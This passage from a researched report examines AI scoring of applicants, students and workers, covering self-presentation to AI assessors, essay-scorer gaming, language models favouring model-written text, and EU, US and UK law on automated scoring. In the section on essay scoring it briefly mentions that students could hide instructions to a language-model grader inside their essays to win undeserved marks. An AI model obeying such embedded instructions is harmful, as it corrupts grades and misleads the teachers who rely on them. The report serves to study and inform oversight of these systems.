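| Imagined job application, representative US sample | 1,166 | 5.46 | 5.00 | 0.30 |
| Imagined application, first of two sessions | 1,138 | 5.85 | 5.60 | 0.26 |

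(The third row reverses the original scale, on which low scores were more analytical.) Four smaller studies by the same team found gaps of 0.22 to 0.72 standard deviations. The researchers couldn't randomly assign applicants in the Upwork study, and although they could randomly assign participants in the other three, the participants' answers had no consequences.

A later experiment combined random assignment with a real reward. To win a place in a pool of research participants, 1,789 people ranked eight attributes, four analytical and four intuitive, by how well each described them. The ranks of the four analytical attributes add up to 18 if someone favours neither kind, and a lower sum means a more analytical self-description. The median sum was 18 for people who expected a human to assess them and 16 for those who expected an algorithm. The typical change was small, equivalent to moving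 one analytical attribute up past two intuitive ones.

People also adjust their answers for human assessors. In the last study in the table, a third group described themselves without expecting any assessment and averaged 5.42 on a seven-point scale. Expecting a human assessor raised the score by 0.18 points, and expecting an AI raised it by 0.43. De Bellis, quoted in the University of St.Gallen's *Artificial intelligence assessment changes human behaviour* (2025), says that in the process "our humanity is lost", but an average change of less than half a point is much smaller than that claim suggests.

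### The belief behind the effect

Goergen and colleagues think people adjust because they believe that AI values analysis. Participants in the college experiment did believe this, rating the AI's emphasis on analytical qualities at 5.79 out of 7 and the human's at 4.19. Those who believed it more strongly also described themselves as more analytical, but that correlation alone can't show that the belief caused them to do so.

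Two further experiments therefore tried to change the belief. In one, some participants wrote down why their expectations about the algorithm might be wrong, then ranked the eight attributes. Their median rank sum was 20, the same as for people who expected a human evaluator. The median was 18 for people who expected the algorithm and had no writing task. In the other experiment, participants wrote down why an algorithm might be able to focus on emotion and intuition. They then presented themselves as slightly more intuitive than people who expected a human did.

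This is good evidence that people present themselves differently depending on who or what they believe is assessing them. Its one weakness is that about a fifth of the people who got the first writing task gave up, far more than in the other groups, and those who stayed may have been unusually willing to reconsider. The researchers also tried a joint process, in which an AI assessed candidates first and a human made the final decision. The median fell halfway between the results for AI alone and for a human alone, so adding a person reduced the effect but didn't remove it.

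### What the 27% means

In the two-session study by Goergen and colleagues, participants described themselves in sessions at least four days apart, and some faced an AI assessor in one session and a human in the other. The researchers then considered a hypothetical employer that accepts anyone with an analytical score above 6. Under that rule, 27% of participants would get the job only if an AI assessed them.

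The researchers, not an employer, chose that cut-off as an illustration, although other cut-offs gave similar patterns. No AI scored anyone. Part of the 27% must also be ordinary inconsistency, because people rarely answer the same questions identically a few days later. A rough calculation suggests that this part is large. It assumes bell-shaped scores with a standard deviation of one point. It also uses the average scores of people who faced both assessors (6.00 with the AI and 5.52 with the human) and a correlation between sessions of about 0.3, which the published statistics imply.

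| | Would pass only with the AI | Would pass only with the human |
|---|---|---|
| With the observed averages | 30% | 11% |
| If the assessor made no difference | 20% | 20% |

The 30% is close to the reported 27%, so the assumptions must be roughly right. By this estimate, the AI raises the share who pass from about 32% to 50%. That would matter to an employer with a fixed cut-off, but it is a smaller change than one might expect from the 27%.

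An employer with a fixed number of places would choose the same people if everyone's score rose by the same amount. The ranking changes only if some people adjust more than others.

### Why an unchanged scorer can lose validity

Suppose two job applicants, Mia and Tom, would rate their own analytical thinking at 5.5 and 5.8 if nobody were judging them. Mia has read that AI rewards logic, so she gives herself 6.3, while Tom still gives himself 5.8. The AI scorer records both answers correctly and ranks Mia first. The scorer hasn't changed since the company tested it on people who didn't know about it, but its scores now partly measure what applicants believe about AI, so that test no longer supports reading them as a measure of analytical thinking. To find out how much validity the scores have lost, the company would have to repeat the test on people who know about the scorer.

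An AI's scores can keep some of their usefulness when people know it is judging them. In the American hiring experiment by Avery and colleagues, about half of the applicants with recorded interviews were told in the invitation that an AI would evaluate them, and the other half were told that people would. The commercial tool's scores still predicted later employment better than recruiters' scores did. Comparing its predictions for the two halves would directly test whether knowing about the AI made the scores less useful.

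Knowing that an AI will score applications can also change who applies. Irlenbusch, Rau and Rilke (2026), in *Human–AI Evaluation and Gender Transparency*, had participants write an application and then decide whether to submit it under different kinds of evaluation. Application rates were 4.6 percentage points lower for women and 3.2 points lower for men when ChatGPT alone would judge than when a human alone would. Rates also fell when a human and ChatGPT shared the task. Women who disliked competition received the highest scores from ChatGPT but applied least often, so employers who use AI to score applications could lose some of the highest-scoring candidates.

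The effect may be smaller when a real job is at stake. Among Avery and colleagues' applicants, the completion rate was three percentage points lower when an AI would do the evaluating, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The interview format mattered far more, as 68% completed a live online interview but only 40% completed a recorded one.

### Captions written for ChatGPT

No independent team appears to have repeated the AI assessment experiments directly. The closest test, *When an AI Judges Your Work* (Almog, Lippman and Martin, 2026), used real work instead of self-descriptions. In November 2024, 208 American online workers each wrote captions for 20 photographs. Some learned that ChatGPT would judge their captions, and others that a graduate student would. A caption in the top 30% for its photograph earned a dollar. GPT-4o, since superseded, and three graduate students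 then scored every caption out of 9.

| | Expected ChatGPT | Expected a human |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 251 characters | 229 characters |
| Time per caption | 85 seconds | 94 seconds |
| Captions with pasted text | 20.1% | 10.4% |
| GPT-4o's average score | 6.05 | 6.32 |
| Graduate students' average score | 5.07 | 4.97 |

People who expected ChatGPT to judge their photo captions wrote more in less time. GPT-4o and the graduate students scored the captions differently and did not agree on which group did better, but among captions of equal length, both preferred those written for a human judge. Almog and colleagues conclude that people write lower-quality captions for an AI judge. This conclusion may be too harsh, because a longer caption often describes a photograph better, and comparing captions of equal length removes this benefit.

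The difference in pasting is also less certain than it looks, because 26 people account for about three-quarters of all the pasted captions. Each of them pasted text in at least 18 of the 20 rounds. If chance had put a few more people like them in one group, the result would have changed noticeably.

The workers seem to have misjudged how their evaluators would score them. An extra 100 characters was associated with about one more point from the graduate students but only half a point from GPT-4o, so workers who cared only about their score should have written more for the graduate students than for GPT-4o.

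### From nonsense essays to language models

People have tested ways to fool essay-scoring engines for decades. For *Stumping e-rater* (2002), Powers and colleagues at ETS invited outsiders to write essays that ETS's engine would score too high or too low. The writers were better at getting scores that were too high, and the most successful essay repeated the same few paragraphs dozens of times. Les Perelman, a former director of writing at MIT, later worked with a group of students to build a program that turned a few keywords into grammatical nonsense, and commercial engines gave its essays high scores. NPR reported in 2018 that students in Utah had found they could do well on a machine-scored test by writing one good paragraph and copying it four times.

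Developers responded with filters, such as the Texas rule that gives a zero to essays that are mostly repeated text. But a filter stops only the tricks someone has thought of, and it doesn't fix a scorer that rewards the wrong features.

Language models should be much harder to fool with a repeated paragraph, but they can still reward features that a writer can add without improving the ideas. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) cites earlier studies in which models acting as judges favoured long answers even when the extra words added nothing. In the caption experiment, however, GPT-4o rewarded length less than people did. The lower scores for hedged interview answers suggest that models can also reward confidence, and some call-centre scoring can reward politeness.

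The evidence on fluent but empty writing is less direct. Models favored complex sentences when marking the English psychology assignments, and a student could exploit that. But those assignments were real attempts to answer the question, so they don't show how the models would mark polished nonsense like Perelman's. *Evaluating Austrian A-Level German Essays with Large Language Models* (2026) adds that students could hide instructions to the model in their essays to earn an undeserved grade.

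### Gaming and real improvement

People who score higher after adapting to a machine aren't necessarily gaming it. Suppose a school lets three students revise essays that both the machine and their teachers scored 3 out of 6. The teachers mark the revisions without seeing the machine's new scores. Each student then writes another essay in class, without help.

| What the student did | Machine's score for the revision | Teachers' score for the revision | Teachers' score for the new essay |
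|---|---|---|---|
| Leila answered an objection to her argument | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Sam added padding and longer words | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Noor submitted a chatbot's rewrite | 5 | 5 | 3 |

The machine's scores rose by 1.3 points on average and the teachers' by 1.0, but the students' unaided writing improved by only 0.3. Leila learned something. Sam gamed the scorer, which the school can see by comparing the machine's score with the teachers'. That comparison wouldn't detect what Noor did, because the rewrite is a better essay. Only the essay written in class shows that Noor's own writing hasn't changed.

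Much of the pasting in the caption experiment was probably similar to Noor's case. The graduate students gave higher scores to captions with pasted text, so the group that expected ChatGPT got higher marks from them.

### Models' taste for model-written text

A chatbot's rewrite may have a further advantage when a model judges it. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, used 2,245 résumés that people had written before chatbots became common. Each model rewrote the summary at the top of the résumé, then chose between its own version and the original. It was given only the two summaries.

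After adjusting for length, style and content, Xu and colleagues found that the large models, all since replaced by newer ones, would choose their own summaries 67–82 percentage points more often than the human ones. GPT-4o had the 82-point gap, which means it would choose its own summary about 91% of the time and the human one 9%. The adjustment can't capture everything that makes a summary good, so 18 people also judged some of the pairs. The models still chose their own summaries in cases where people thought the human version was better.

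In simulated shortlists for 24 occupations, candidates with résumé summaries written by the judging model were 23–60% more likely to get an interview than equally qualified candidates with human-written ones. A real screener would usually see the whole résumé, where differences in experience should matter more than the style of one paragraph.

Applicants may not need to guess which model an employer uses, since newer evidence suggests that almost any good model might do. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which five models chose between human and model-written descriptions of products, papers and films. The models chose GPT-4's product descriptions 77–95% of the time, while human judges chose them only 36% of the time. But the models favoured their own text over other models' text by just 1.9 percentage points, with a margin of error that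 includes zero. The study could have detected a preference of about four points or more, so any preference for their own text was small. Xu and colleagues' results partly agree, since GPT-4o favoured DeepSeek-V3's summaries over its own.

Researchers haven't settled why language models favor their own answers. In a medical test, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that every model ranked its own answers higher than the other judges ranked them. Hiding which model wrote each answer removed only about 8% of the bias, so the models were probably responding to the answers themselves and not to a name. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) removed style as a factor by having ten models judge selections from a shared list of story requirements. The preference disappeared when the models didn't know who had made each selection. Together, these results suggest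 that the bias most likely comes from style, which would explain why models also favor one another's writing.

*Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) cites a finding that model-based scorers tend to rate GPT-written text above human writing. A student who refuses to use a chatbot could therefore get a lower mark than one who uses one, even if their essays are equally good.

Xu and colleagues tried two remedies. Telling the model to ignore whether a human or an AI had written the summary cut the preference from 82% to 61% for GPT-4o and from 79% to 30% for Llama 3.3 70B. Letting two much smaller models vote alongside GPT-4o cut it to 30%. That second result is less impressive than it looks, because if the smaller models had voted at random, GPT-4o's preference would still have halved, to 41%, and so would any preference it had for the better candidate. An employer should check that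 a panel like this can still recognize a good résumé.

### When anyone can write a tailored letter

Employers used to learn something about an applicant from a cover letter because a good one took effort. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied applications for coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where workers send a short proposal and a price. Before chatbots, tailoring a proposal to the job one standard deviation better raised a worker's chance of being hired as much as lowering the price by $26. Better tailoring also predicted who would complete the job successfully. After language models came into wide use, employers gave tailoring much less weight, and it no longer predicted success.

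*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) examined the same site before and after April 2023, when it gave some paying members a tool that writes their letters. Workers who had written the least tailored letters improved the most, which narrowed the differences between applicants. The correlation between tailoring and getting a reply then fell by 52%. It also fell for letters written without the tool, because employers couldn't tell which were which.

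Employers gave more weight to workers' reputation scores on the site, which reflect past jobs. The correlation between these scores and employers' replies rose by 22%. Past work is harder to fake than a letter, but relying on it makes it harder for newcomers to get a first job.

How much this harms hiring is less clear. Galdin and Silbert simulated a market in which written proposals carry no information. In this simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring, completed jobs or wages in the months after the tool arrived. Both findings could hold because the simulation predicted only a 1.5% fall in the overall hiring rate, so total hiring could stay nearly the same while the work went to less able people. The real market also kept some of the information that the simulation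 removed.

Other experiments support this. In one described by Columbia Business School, generative AI reduced evaluators' ability to tell skilled candidates from less-qualified ones by 4–9%. *Labor market signals* (2026) reports that language models improved cover letters, especially those of weaker applicants, but didn't bring more interview invitations, because the gains were mostly in standard passages that recruiters care little about. When recruiters learned that applicants were using models, they valued good human-written letters more. A model that prefers model-written text could instead reward the letters that now give the least information about the applicant.

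### How much to tell people

Fairness is a strong reason to tell people what a scorer looks for. *When algorithms evaluate people* argues that without clear criteria, applicants facing AI video interviews may struggle to judge whether they are ready. They also can't recognize or contest a mistaken score. But disclosing the criteria also shows people what to imitate. The law sometimes requires disclosure, though employers and schools usually still have to decide how much detail to give.

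People still adjust their behaviour when they aren't told how they will be assessed. Goergen and colleagues surveyed 1,421 applicants who had just played recruitment games made by the company Equalture, which hadn't said who or what would assess them. Equalture's software doesn't use AI, according to the Rotterdam School of Management (2025), but applicants leaned towards thinking that an algorithm was judging them. The more strongly they suspected this, the more they reported adjusting their behaviour, though the correlation was weak (0.12). Secrecy also gives an advantage to applicants who can pay a coach or ask a friend who has already been through the process.

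Telling people only that an AI will judge them may be the worst choice. Participants in the AI assessment experiments were told only this, and they guessed which qualities an AI would score highly. Klesse, one of the researchers, advises organizations to disclose the criteria as well and to check regularly whether applicants have changed their behaviour. In the experiments that challenged people's beliefs, participants who thought about an algorithm's capacity for intuition presented themselves as more intuitive. This suggests that better information could correct people's guesses, and that they would then change how they present themselves to match it.

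Publishing a criterion is riskier the more easily people can meet it without having the quality it is meant to measure. A school can safely announce that it rewards a good reply to an opposing view, because a student who writes one has done what the school wanted. If it announced that long words raise the score, students would use longer words without necessarily writing better. A scorer that works only while people don't know what it counts is a weak measure, and some people will find out anyway.

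Self-descriptions are harder to assess, because anyone can claim to be analytical. An employer that wants analytical people would do better to give candidates a set of figures with a mistake in it, tell them they will be judged on finding it, and supervise them so that they can't use a chatbot.

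## What the law requires of automated scoring

Lawmakers have begun to require schools and employers to tell people how software will score them, to test the software for bias, to have a person review its output and to keep records. The European Union has the most detailed rules, but most of them won't apply until December 2027. In the United States, two lawsuits are testing how far older laws on discrimination and consumer reports cover scoring software, and several states have added rules of their own. Britain relies mainly on its data protection law and, for exams, on the regulator Ofqual.

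### The EU's high-risk list

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems according to their use. In education, its high-risk list includes systems that decide admission to a school or university, evaluate what students have learned, or assess what level of education suits them. In employment, the list includes systems that filter job applications, evaluate candidates, help decide promotion or dismissal, or monitor and evaluate workers' performance. Essay marking, interview scoring, call scoring and yearly ratings all fit these descriptions.

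The Act exempts some minor uses. Its preamble gives the example of software that flags past grades departing from a teacher's usual pattern, so a university that used a model only to check its teachers' marking for inconsistency might qualify. An employer that uses a model to score its staff almost certainly wouldn't, because the exemption never covers profiling, which in EU law includes automated evaluation of someone's performance at work.

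The main duties fall on two parties:

| Provider (whoever develops the system and puts it on the market) | User (the school or employer) |
|---|---|
| Manage known risks and check the data for bias | Follow the provider's instructions and monitor the system |
| State how accurate the system is | Tell workers and their representatives before using it at work |
| Build in automatic logs | Keep the logs for at least six months |
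| Design the system so that a person can oversee it | Assign trained people with the authority to overrule it |
| Assess the system against the Act before selling it | Tell people when it helps make decisions about them |

A person whom a decision seriously affects can also ask the user to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but sets no minimum, so it doesn't settle whether a QWK of 0.65 is good enough for a degree mark. It leaves the details to technical standards and lets most providers of scoring systems assess their own systems. Someone who uses a general-purpose system for a high-risk purpose can legally become its provider, so a university that built its own marking tool on a chat model might have to meet the requirements in both columns of the table.

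These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 because the technical standards weren't ready. Until then, the main protection is the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which restricts decisions that significantly affect someone and are made by software alone. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that calculating a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. The same reasoning could apply to a company that scores interviews, even if a manager at the employer formally approves the shortlist.

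### Emotion in a voice and emotion in a text

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned the sale or use of AI to infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The European Commission's guidelines limit the ban to systems that use biometric data, meaning data from a person's body or behaviour, such as the face, the voice or the rhythm of typing. Written words don't count. The distinction divides call-centre software in ways that may surprise the people who buy it:

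| What the software does | Position under the Commission's reading |
|---|---|
| Infers from an agent's voice that the agent is angry | Banned |
| Rates the words in an agent's chat messages as negative | Outside the ban, but high-risk if the employer uses it to evaluate the agent |
| Infers from a customer's voice that the customer is angry | Outside the ban, unless it is really a way to monitor the agent |
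| Notes that an agent raised their voice, and infers nothing from it | Outside the ban |

A model that scores a call from its transcript should fall outside the ban because it reads only the words, while one that takes the audio directly could fall inside it if it infers an emotion. The Commission's guidelines draw this distinction, but they aren't binding, and the Court of Justice could read the ban more broadly, since the sentence that contains it doesn't mention biometric data. The distinction also has little to do with accuracy, since software can misjudge a polite but unhappy agent from a transcript as easily as from a recording.

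California now has a similar ban. On 30 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed a law that bars employers from using biometric data to predict a worker's emotional state, according to ABC News' *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). The California Federation of Labor Unions (2026), which co-sponsored the bill, AB 1883, says the law also forbids employers from collecting workers' neural data.

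### Adverse impact and *Mobley v. Workday*

American federal law has no list of high-risk uses. Its main protection is Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bans job discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The ban covers adverse impact, which American courts call disparate impact: a markedly lower selection rate for one group, whatever the employer intended. Federal guidelines from 1978 supply a rule of thumb:

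impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the most-selected group

Agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 between two groups' selection rates as evidence of adverse impact. Among TOEFL test takers whom ETS had rated high, the Gemma scorer put the essays of 56% of East Asian speakers and 79% of European speakers in the high band. If an employer had hired only people in that band, the ratio for these test takers would have been 0.71.

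An employer can defend a test with a low ratio by showing that it is related to the job and necessary for the business. The applicant can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally useful alternative with less impact. The test's validity therefore becomes a legal question. Agreement with recruiters is weak evidence of validity, because the recruiters may share the bias. Evidence that scores predict job performance would be much better, but even the commercial interview tool that Avery and colleagues studied still lacks it.

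*Mobley v. Workday* concerns whether the company that makes the software can be liable too. Workday sells recruitment software, including a feature that measures how well an applicant's skills match a job. Derek Mobley sued in 2023, and three other applicants have since joined him. They allege that the software discriminated by race, age, sex and disability. In 2024 Judge Rita Lin, of the federal court in San Francisco, let the case proceed on the theory that Workday acts as an agent of the employers who use its tools. In May 2025 she allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim as a group. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), a law firm, explains that this approval is preliminary and that the court will review it more strictly after the two sides exchange evidence. In March 2026 Lin held that the federal ban on practices with an adverse impact on older workers also protects job applicants.

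Press reports often reduce her ruling of 22 June 2026 to the statement that Workday must face the lawsuit. Maatman, Brown and Underwood (2026), in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, set out four separate decisions:

- The claims under California's employment discrimination law can proceed, because the plaintiffs adequately alleged that Workday designs and runs the tools from its California headquarters. The judge rejected the argument that this would stretch state law beyond the state's borders.
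- One plaintiff, Jill Hughes, can proceed with her disability claim. It alleges that hiring software can treat signs such as medical leave as indicators of illness.
- Another plaintiff, FaithLinh Rowe, can't claim discrimination against her as an Asian American in this complaint, because she hadn't asked permission to add the claim.
- The plaintiffs can't argue, in this complaint, that Workday is liable as an employer because it used the tools to hire its own staff. They hadn't had permission to add that theory either.

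The judge ruled on what the plaintiffs may try to prove and made no finding that the software discriminates. Workday told Reuters that the claims are false and that its tools assess only qualifications and don't make hiring decisions (*Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools*, Claims Journal, 2026). On 6 July the judge refused to let the company appeal the age ruling immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

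The most useful part of the June ruling for people scored by software may be its holding that California law makes an agent directly liable for its own regulated activities. The judge rejected Workday's argument that its liability as an agent depended on whether its customers were liable. A company that does its interview scoring in California could therefore face claims from applicants in other states, even if none of them sues an employer.

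### The federal retreat from adverse impact

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces Title VII, supported Mobley's case in 2024, but federal policy has since reversed. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give adverse-impact enforcement a low priority. *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) reports that the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel went further on 9 June 2026, arguing that the Commission's adverse-impact guidelines conflict with Title VII. Attorneys general from 14 states replied on 17 September that the adverse-impact doctrine remains valid and that they will enforce it.

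The memo does not bind courts or private plaintiffs. Congress wrote adverse impact into Title VII in 1991, and only Congress or the Supreme Court can remove it. But in practice, the federal retreat from enforcement leaves applicants to bring these cases themselves. They often don't know that software scored them, and they almost never have the selection rates that would show a pattern, whereas a federal agency can demand those records before anyone sues.

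### *Kistler v. Eightfold*: a score as a consumer report

A second lawsuit does not require proof of bias. Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, two job applicants in California, sued Eightfold AI on 20 January 2026. They allege that its platform gathers information on applicants from sources such as social media profiles, location data and internet activity, and uses it to score their likelihood of success from 0 to 5. Bloomberg Government's *Eightfold AI Sued Over ‘Hidden’ Reports on Job Applicants* (2026) names Microsoft and Chevron among the company's customers.

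The plaintiffs argue that such a score is a consumer report, like a background check. If it is, the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 requires an employer to tell applicants in a separate document that it will obtain a report, and to get their written permission. Before rejecting an applicant because of the report, the employer must provide a copy. The applicant can dispute errors, and the reporting agency must investigate. According to the National Law Review, damages run from $100 to $1,000 for each wilful violation, so a class of a million applicants could claim between $100 million and $1 billion.

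Eightfold denies the allegations and says it works with data that candidates intentionally shared or its customers provided. In its motion to dismiss, summarized in MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026), it argued that it makes software for employers' internal use and isn't a reporting agency. The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, heard the motion on 4 August. On 1 October, Mills still described the question as open. Federal guidance from 2024 had supported the plaintiffs' reading, but the Trump administration withdrew it in 2025. The law firm Epstein Becker Green (2026) notes that the withdrawal didn't change the statute.

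A win for the plaintiffs would help some applicants more than others. An applicant can prove that a profile lists the wrong employer and have it corrected, but a score of 2 for adaptability is a judgment, and it is harder to say what a correction would be. The plaintiffs' theory also fits Eightfold's alleged profiles better than an interview tool that scores only what an applicant said to one employer, because Congress wrote the 1970 law for companies that assemble information about people and pass it on. Still, the right to see a score would be new for most applicants, and many errors like those in earlier cases, such as a misheard word in a transcript, are easy to spot once someone can look.

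### State and city rules

American states' laws on automated scoring have diverged. This table shows them as of December 2026, based mainly on the accounts by Epstein Becker Green and Mills.

| Place | Main rule on scoring workers or applicants | In force |
|---|---|---|
| New York City | Yearly independent bias audit, published results, ten business days' notice | Since July 2023 |
| Illinois | Notice when AI is used in hiring, discipline, firing and similar decisions; liability for discriminatory results | Since January 2026 |
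| Texas | Ban on using AI with the intent to discriminate | Since January 2026 |
| Colorado | Notice and disclosure for consequential decisions | From 1 January 2027 |
| California (SB 947) | No firing or discipline by AI alone | From 1 July 2027 |
| Connecticut | Written notice of the tool, its purpose and the data it uses | From October 2027 |

California's SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, is the most direct attempt to require human review before an automated score has consequences. Governor Newsom vetoed a broader version in October 2025 because, according to HR Dive, he objected that it imposed "unfocused notification requirements" on businesses using even the most innocuous tools. He signed SB 947 on 30 September 2026.

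California's No Robo Bosses Act forbids employers from relying only on an automated system to discipline or fire someone. According to Bot Mutiny's *California signs No Robo Bosses Act limiting AI firings* (2026), an employer that relies "primarily" on such a system must have a human reviewer corroborate the decision with other information, such as a manager's evaluation, peer reviews or the personnel file. The employer must also give the worker written notice that AI was the primary basis, a description of the data it used, and the name of a person who can explain the decision. Workers can also ask to see the data, according to *The California tech bills passed in session’s final hours* (2026), from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office. Each violation carries a $500 penalty, and workers can sue.

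How much SB 947 restricts employers will depend largely on how the word "primarily" is interpreted. An employer might say that a call-scoring system was one factor among several, even if every other factor repeated its scores. SB 947 also applies only to discipline and firing, so it may not cover a low yearly rating that costs someone a bonus. California's privacy regulations, which take effect in January 2027, also cover hiring and pay. When automated technology replaces human decision-making, they require disclosures and, with exceptions, a chance to opt out.

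Colorado, by contrast, has reduced its requirements. Its 2024 law would have required employers to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination and carry out risk assessments. Elon Musk's company xAI sued in April 2026, arguing that a duty to avoid "differential treatment or impact" compels speech and imposes the state's ideology on private systems. The Justice Department joined the suit, and the court paused enforcement. In May the legislature replaced the law with SB 26-189, which drops the risk programmes and yearly impact assessments but keeps notice and disclosure duties. The state published draft rules in August and took comments until 26 October. Epstein Becker Green reports that xAI can renew its challenge once the rules are final.

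Weak enforcement has limited the effect of New York City's law. A state audit in December 2025 called the city's approach "ineffective" and found misdirected complaints and superficial reviews. Mills reports that the city has since started its own investigations and issued its first real fines, of up to $1,500 per violation per day. The bias audits the law requires are also limited. Auditors calculate impact ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity, and for a tool that gives scores, they compare the shares of each group that score above the median. The law doesn't require a tool to reach any particular ratio, or its scores to predict anything about the job. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.6 and keep using the tool, although the published figure might help someone sue.

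### Britain

Ofqual regulates school and vocational qualifications in England. In a policy paper of April 2024, it said an exam board can't use AI as the only marker of a student's work, because Ofqual's rules require human judgment. Boards can use AI for other tasks, such as checking the quality of examiners' marking. A system like the Texas engine, which decides most scores alone, would not be acceptable for GCSEs or A-levels. Ofqual doesn't regulate degrees, so universities have more freedom, as do schools that mark their own internal assessments.

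Britain loosened its rules on solely automated decisions in February 2026, when the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced most of the restriction inherited from the GDPR. An employer can now generally let software make a significant decision about someone without human involvement, unless the decision relies on sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. The employer must tell the person about the decision and let them comment on it, challenge it and have a human step in. The Equality Act 2010 bans practices that put a protected group at a particular disadvantage without good justification, whether a person or a program applies them.

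These safeguards apply only to decisions made without "meaningful" human involvement. A manager who sees a low call score and listens to the calls before deciding on a warning is clearly involved, while one who approves forty warnings in an hour probably isn't. The worker gets the same letter either way. Pannini and Benassi found that agents in some call centres already have trouble getting a manager to review a score.

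### Do human reviewers correct a biased machine?

All of these legal systems rely heavily on human review of the output. The experimental evidence that such review works is mixed, and the results of the studies closest to hiring are discouraging.

In 2025, Kyra Wilson and colleagues at the University of Washington tested how AI recommendations affect hiring choices by having 528 people screen applicants for 16 occupations. They controlled the quality of the résumés and signalled race through names and memberships. Participants chose applicants from different racial groups at equal rates when they had no AI recommendations or unbiased ones. When the recommendations favoured one group, participants favoured it too, in up to 90% of cases. Taking a test of unconscious associations beforehand made participants 13% more likely to pick applicants who didn't fit racial stereotypes, which is far too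 little to undo the effect. The applicants were imaginary, and a recruiter who will have to work with the person hired may take more care.

Professionals didn't do much better in an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, published the same year. About 1,400 human resources and banking workers in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI. They were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as one programmed to be fair. In interviews afterwards, participants said they put their company's interests before fairness and wanted guidance on when to overrule the advice.

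Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands, with 2,854 participants in total, on decisions about which teacher's contract not to renew. Participants were no more likely to follow a prediction from an algorithm than the same prediction from a human expert. In the second experiment, members of the public were more likely to follow advice that matched an ethnic stereotype, whether it came from an algorithm or an expert, but civil servants in the third experiment were not. The researchers suggest that officials were more alert because of a recent scandal in which Dutch authorities, with the help of an algorithm, had wrongly accused families of childcare benefit fraud.

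The best field evidence comes from a Pennsylvania county where software scores reports of possible child neglect. A technical fault had given some families the wrong score. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues found in 2020 that call workers, who didn't know about the fault, were more likely to overrule a score when it was wrong. The workers had spoken to the caller and could look up the family's records.

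That difference in information probably explains much of the disagreement. A reviewer who sees only a résumé and a recommendation has little reason to prefer one qualified applicant to another, so a biased recommendation can decide the choice. A reviewer with separate evidence can notice that the score doesn't fit, as the teacher in Lowell did when she compared her students' essays with their scores. SB 947's corroboration requirement follows the same logic, but it works only if the other evidence is independent of the score. A manager's evaluation isn't independent if the manager wrote it after looking at the dashboard. It would be safer for reviewers to record their own judgment before they see the system's output.

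Human review also takes time. Suppose a call-centre agent faces dismissal over a month of 400 calls that average 20 minutes. Listening to all of them would take 133 hours. Listening to a random sample of 20 would take under seven, but if the agent's true pass rate on a criterion is 80%, the sample would typically misjudge it by about nine percentage points. That is precise enough to catch a large error by the software but too rough to settle a dispute over three points. A reviewer allowed only ten minutes per case can do little more than sign off on the software's score.

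Reviewers also need the authority to disagree with the system, and some protection when they do. If a company tracks how often supervisors overrule the system and treats a high rate as a problem, supervisors will learn to agree with it. The AI Act requires overseers to have competence, training and authority, and requires providers to make them aware of their tendency to rely on the machine. Awareness is probably not enough, given the small effect of the test in Wilson's experiment. Ben Green, who reviewed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms in 2022, concluded that people mostly can't do what such policies expect of them, and that the policies can make bad software seem legitimate. Green proposes reversing the burden of proof, so that an agency would have to show that its form of oversight works before using the system.

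An employer could test its reviewers inexpensively by adding a few cases with deliberately wrong scores to their queue, counting how many they catch, and correcting all the planted scores before anyone acts on them.

### Proposals for oversight and what they cost

Testing experts, regulators and labour groups have proposed many of the same measures. Several are already law somewhere, usually for one kind of scoring.

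| Measure | Who proposes or requires it |
|---|---|
| Validation for each use | Williamson, Xi and Breyer, for tests |
| Results for each group | WestEd, for tests; New York City, for hiring |
| A new assessment after a substantial change | The EU's AI Act |
| Notice that AI will score people, and on what criteria | Klesse, for notice of both; Illinois and the EU, for notice of AI use |
| Reasons for a decision | The EU's AI Act; California, for firing and discipline |
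| Appeal to a person | Britain, for decisions made by software alone |
| Records of scores and decisions | The EU's AI Act |

Epstein Becker Green advises employers to begin with an inventory of every tool that affects a decision about staff or applicants, including features hidden inside larger HR software. Without one, an employer may overlook a scorer and so never validate it.

Validating a model for each use is the most valuable measure, but it also takes the most work. Results from one English university didn't carry over to the others, so a vendor's single study isn't enough. A department may not, however, have enough marked work to validate the model on every assignment brief. A sensible compromise is to match the effort to the stakes. A department might check a handful of essays before using a model for feedback on drafts, and a few hundred before letting it influence degree marks.

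Reliable results by group are even more expensive to get, because figures for small groups vary more by chance. Suppose a tool passes half of a large group of applicants, and members of a group of 20 are equally likely to pass. The small group's impact ratio will still fall below 0.8 about 13% of the time, compared with about 0.2% if the group had 200 people. Few employers hire on that scale for one job. They could pool data from several years or several firms, but the vendor may have replaced the model by then.

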